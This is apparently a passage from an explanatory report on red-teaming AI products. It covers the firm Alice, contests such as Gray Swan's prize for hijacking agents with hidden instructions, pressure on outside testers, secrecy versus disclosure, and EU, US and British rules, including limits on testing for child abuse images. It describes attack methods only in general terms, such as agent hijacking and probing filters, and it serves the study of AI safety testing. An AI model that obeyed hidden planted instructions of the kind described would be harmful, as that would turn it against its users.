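Schwartz's claim about the archive is plausible but unproven on this evidence. In its account of its work on FLUX, Alice credits the prompts to subject matter experts and doesn't mention Rabbit Hole, so a reader can't separate the archive's value from the experts' skill. Neither Microsoft's paper nor the account of the Safety Index compares tests built from recorded abuse with tests that experts invent or software generates.

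A fair comparison would give three teams the same model, budget and deadline before a launch. One would work from the archive, one from its own expertise and one with automated tools. A few months after the launch, the researchers would see which weaknesses real users had exploited and check which team had found them beforehand. Counting only the failures each team found could favor the automated team, because software can produce thousands of variations that no abuser would bother to try.

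## Who should test AI products, and what do industry practice and the law require?

To test its product by attacking it, a developer can use its own staff, hire a firm such as Alice, offer prizes to the public or give a government institute access. None of these options is best at everything. Staff usually get the fullest access, but their findings might delay their own employer's launch. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it may see only what the developer agrees to show. Alice falls between the two in both access and independence. European rules come closer than US rules to requiring the testing Schwartz recommends, but only for the most capable models.

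### Staff, contractors, contests and governments

Staff testers can start early, look at how engineers trained a model and tell them directly what went wrong. Microsoft's in-house red team works this way. But familiarity with a model can make testers predictable. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. One interviewee warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative.

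A contractor can provide specialists whom a developer may not be able to keep on staff. Few companies as small as Black Forest Labs employ experts in child abuse, extremism and fraud. A contractor can also get deep access to a model. Alice, for example, attacked versions of FLUX that hadn't yet had safety training. But the client chooses what the contractor tests, pays for the work and can usually decide what the public learns about it.

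Contests bring in many more people. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online arena where anyone can try to trick AI models for money. Nusca (2026) reports in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* that the company's October contest offered $300,000 for hijacking agents with hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Contestants have no reason to be lenient because they earn money by breaking a model, whereas a contractor may be paid the same whatever it finds.

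However, the public arena offers only models with their guardrails on, and contestants focus on whatever earns prize money. Crowds with limited time can also miss harder problems. In one exercise that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, which are much like hiring a contractor. Vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test unguarded models.

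Government institutes can hire skilled testers. The experts who led the drafting of Europe's rules for advanced models praised Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped by salaries well above normal government pay. They also noted that the institute has no regulation to enforce. It therefore has to rely on developers' cooperation to see a model before launch.

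A government tester can also face political pressure, since a government might want a favourable result for a national champion or an unfavourable one for a company it dislikes. The American testing centre, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

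Alice has specialist knowledge and the access its clients give it, but it is weaker on independence and on publishing its findings. It is therefore best used as one tester among several, which is how Amazon has used it. Few people in the industry would dispute Schwartz's case for hiring outsiders. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI labs in which 98% agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The harder problem is what happens when those teams find a flaw that is expensive to fix.

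### When testers find too much

Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for outsourcing firms, so they are the study's closest match to Alice's staff. Both described pressure to go easy. One said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the defenders) win to save trouble later.

The other had tested an AI system for forecasting the weather. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the system. They also generated fake reports of weather disasters. The leadership at first thought these might make good social media promotion, but then grew furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The team disabled the monitoring features that the attacks relied on, but the defenders couldn't repair the underlying weakness.

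These are two people's accounts, and neither worked for Alice. The interviewees were young, mostly new to the job and partly recruited through one another, so the study can't measure how common such pressure is. It does show that using an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence. Staff testers had similar problems. An engineer at an online retailer said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least".

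Late testing makes this pressure worse. Eleven interviewees said testing began after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can require rebuilding part of the product and missing a launch date. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are easier to make.

The MacArthur Foundation attributes a similar conclusion to a project it funded, saying red-teaming can be more effective when it shapes systems still in development. The project's report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), makes the narrower point that public red-teaming events let people judge systems that companies have already built but give them no say in systems still in development. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and watched three such events. They were as concerned with power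 as with effectiveness, and they didn't measure how much harm earlier testing would prevent.

Still, there are strong practical reasons to start early. A developer could follow Schwartz's advice to test before launch by testing the week before, but might then have time only to add a filter, not to retrain the model. Alice's work on early versions of FLUX is a better example to follow.

The interviews also give some support to Schwartz's interest in real abusers. A manager told one tester not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. That assumption is risky, since Microsoft's testers often succeeded with simple methods, and an archive of known attacks is a good way to check it. Another company recruited particularly aggressive users for its red team. A company can learn from real behaviour this way without buying access to an archive, although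 it would need to be careful about whom it invited.

### A word that covers almost anything

Feffer and colleagues make the main criticism of red-teaming, which is that it has no agreed definition. The US government's 2023 definition was broad, covering any organised attempt to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with its developer's help. It doesn't specify which flaws matter, who should look for them, what resources they need or what should happen to the findings. An afternoon of testing by three interns and three months of work by thirty specialists could arguably both satisfy it.

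The researchers examined six exercises, involving models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some had a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. The testers included hand-picked experts, paid crowds and other language models. Examples of the harmful behaviour found were published in only half the cases. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks, but no common standard required the others to release anything.

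Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them much. They object to treating the word "red-teaming" as proof of safety, but they don't think the practice is worthless. Their evidence consists of what companies had disclosed by early 2024, and they accept that companies may use red-teaming well in private.

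They list questions that a red-teaming exercise should answer, and Alice's public material answers some of them. The first question is what the testers attacked. For FLUX, Alice says that it tested early versions and explains which kinds of input it used. The scale of ViSAFE Bench is also clear.

Alice is also fairly specific about which threat the testers had in mind. The abuses it looked for in FLUX, such as deepfakes, are much more specific than "harmful content". A fuller answer would also describe the attacker. Someone with ten minutes and a free account poses a different threat from a group that downloads and retrains the model, and a product might resist one but not the other.

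Alice's answer on success is the weakest. It gives no failure rates for FLUX and doesn't include the rate Black Forest Labs would have considered too high for a launch. Suppose the testers had got 40 unsafe images from 500 prompts before the retraining and 10 from a fresh set of 500 afterwards. Alice could publish real figures like these in one sentence, and a customer would learn more from them than from an endorsement. ViSAFE Bench reports a result, but it compares products and doesn't show what happens after a client hires Alice.

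*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that computer security has already solved some of these problems. An ordinary security red team first agrees rules of engagement with the client, which set out what the team may attack and how, and then imitates a realistic adversary. Sinha and colleagues think AI red-teaming often does neither. Schwartz's emphasis on threat actors is a good response to the lack of realistic adversaries, and probably the best general argument for his approach. Written rules could also ease the pressure on testers, because a client would find it harder to call off an attack it had agreed to in advance.

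### The case for secrecy, and against it

Schwartz's refusal to tell Bloomberg which models his company had tested is understandable up to a point. Developers show a red-teaming firm unreleased products with the safeguards off, and they would hire another firm if it revealed what it saw. Details of a working attack can also help abusers, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. Some of the developers in Feffer and colleagues' review didn't publish examples from national security tests for that reason.

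However, neither reason does much to justify hiding a model's name after release. An abuser learns almost nothing from hearing that Alice tested a particular model, and Amazon has named ActiveFence in its own reports on Nova. Schwartz may have had no choice, since a client can insist on confidentiality in its contract and then decide whether the public learns about the test.

This matters because people outside the companies rely on the testing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that developers present red-teaming as proof of their responsibility and regulators count on it to prevent harm, while the public knows "precious little" about how testers do the work. If Alice gave a client a damning report and the client launched anyway, outsiders would probably never find out. They also can't check whether a tester was lenient with a paying client.

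A client could avoid helping attackers by keeping the prompts secret, and still publish the version tested, the kinds of harm, the number of attempts and the failure rates before and after repairs. For the attacks themselves, security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a flaw privately and publish it once the developer has had time to respond. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to do the same, but they warn that some AI flaws have no known fix and may need longer delays. The client could also show the full results to a regulator, which is roughly what Europe has chosen.

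### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission is reviewing that threshold. The requirement took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers would follow a year later.

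The law's article on testing doesn't require outside testers or specify how much testing should happen before launch and how much after. A code of practice fills in those details. Developers can sign the code or comply with the law in another way. The people who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs it to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and to monitor the model for as long as it remains available. If the company changes a model enough to undermine its earlier reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, it must repeat the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Schwartz's advice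 on timing is similar, although he wants stress tests every day.

The code also requires a company to have outside evaluators test its model before launch. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. After launch, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one. It can't punish evaluators for their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of those findings by more than 30 business days.

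It's unclear whether Alice would count as independent. The code rules out anyone with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but doesn't say whether an ordinary testing fee creates dependence. The sensible reading would depend on how much of the tester's revenue comes from the developer, because a firm that gets 1% of its revenue that way can afford to lose the contract more easily than one that gets 40%. A small specialist that relies on one client might therefore fail a test that a larger company passes.

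Parts of the code call for work much like the threat intelligence ActiveFence did for years. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse a model, and the suggestions for monitoring a model after launch include watching public forums and social media.

But the code gives less weight to the harms Alice knows best. Every company that signs must assess four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images appear only among the examples a company should consider when it looks for further risks. The chapter also covers models, not the products built on them, so it doesn't require the retailer with the refund agent to test anything.

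The European code partly matches the self-regulation Schwartz proposed in 2023, since developers commented on the drafts and signing is optional. But a binding law backs the code, and developers who don't sign still have to test.

### What American law requires

The United States briefly had a similar requirement. According to Singh and colleagues, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, to red-team them and share the results. The government's standards agency was to write rigorous standards for judging those results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

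CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a later order from the Trump administration asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. The administration's framework, finalised in August 2026, tests models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It therefore provides for outside testing by the government before launch, but companies don't have to take part.

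The White House hasn't published the framework, so it is hard to say much more about it. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials announced it without disclosing the measures they would use or when companies would start. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government tester can evidently be as secretive as a contractor, and the argument about client trust is weaker when the tester works for the public.

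States have focused on disclosure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must also report serious safety incidents after launch. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

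These state laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon. They put little pressure on developers to test for the fraud, harassment and sexual abuse that ActiveFence spent its early years tracking.

### The images nobody may make

The law can restrict testing of whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images. In Britain it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child, even if a computer generates it. American federal law also prohibits producing and possessing child sexual abuse images and has no general exemption for red-teamers. Testers can check for most other harms by asking a model for harmful output, but if they get it to generate one of these images, they could be committing a crime.

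Testers can partly work around this. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter in front of it blocks abusive requests. They can also test separately whether a model will draw naked adults and whether it will draw children, then infer what it might do if someone combined the two. But neither method shows directly what the complete product would produce, and a filter that blocks a thousand known requests may miss one written in a new code. Knowledge of abusers' language helps with the filter test, so records like Alice's are useful there.

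In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection organisations, check whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. This testing would carry risks, so somebody would have to control who is authorised, store or destroy the results, and look after the people who see them. Several of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed said their employers offered no formal psychological support even for ordinary harmful content.
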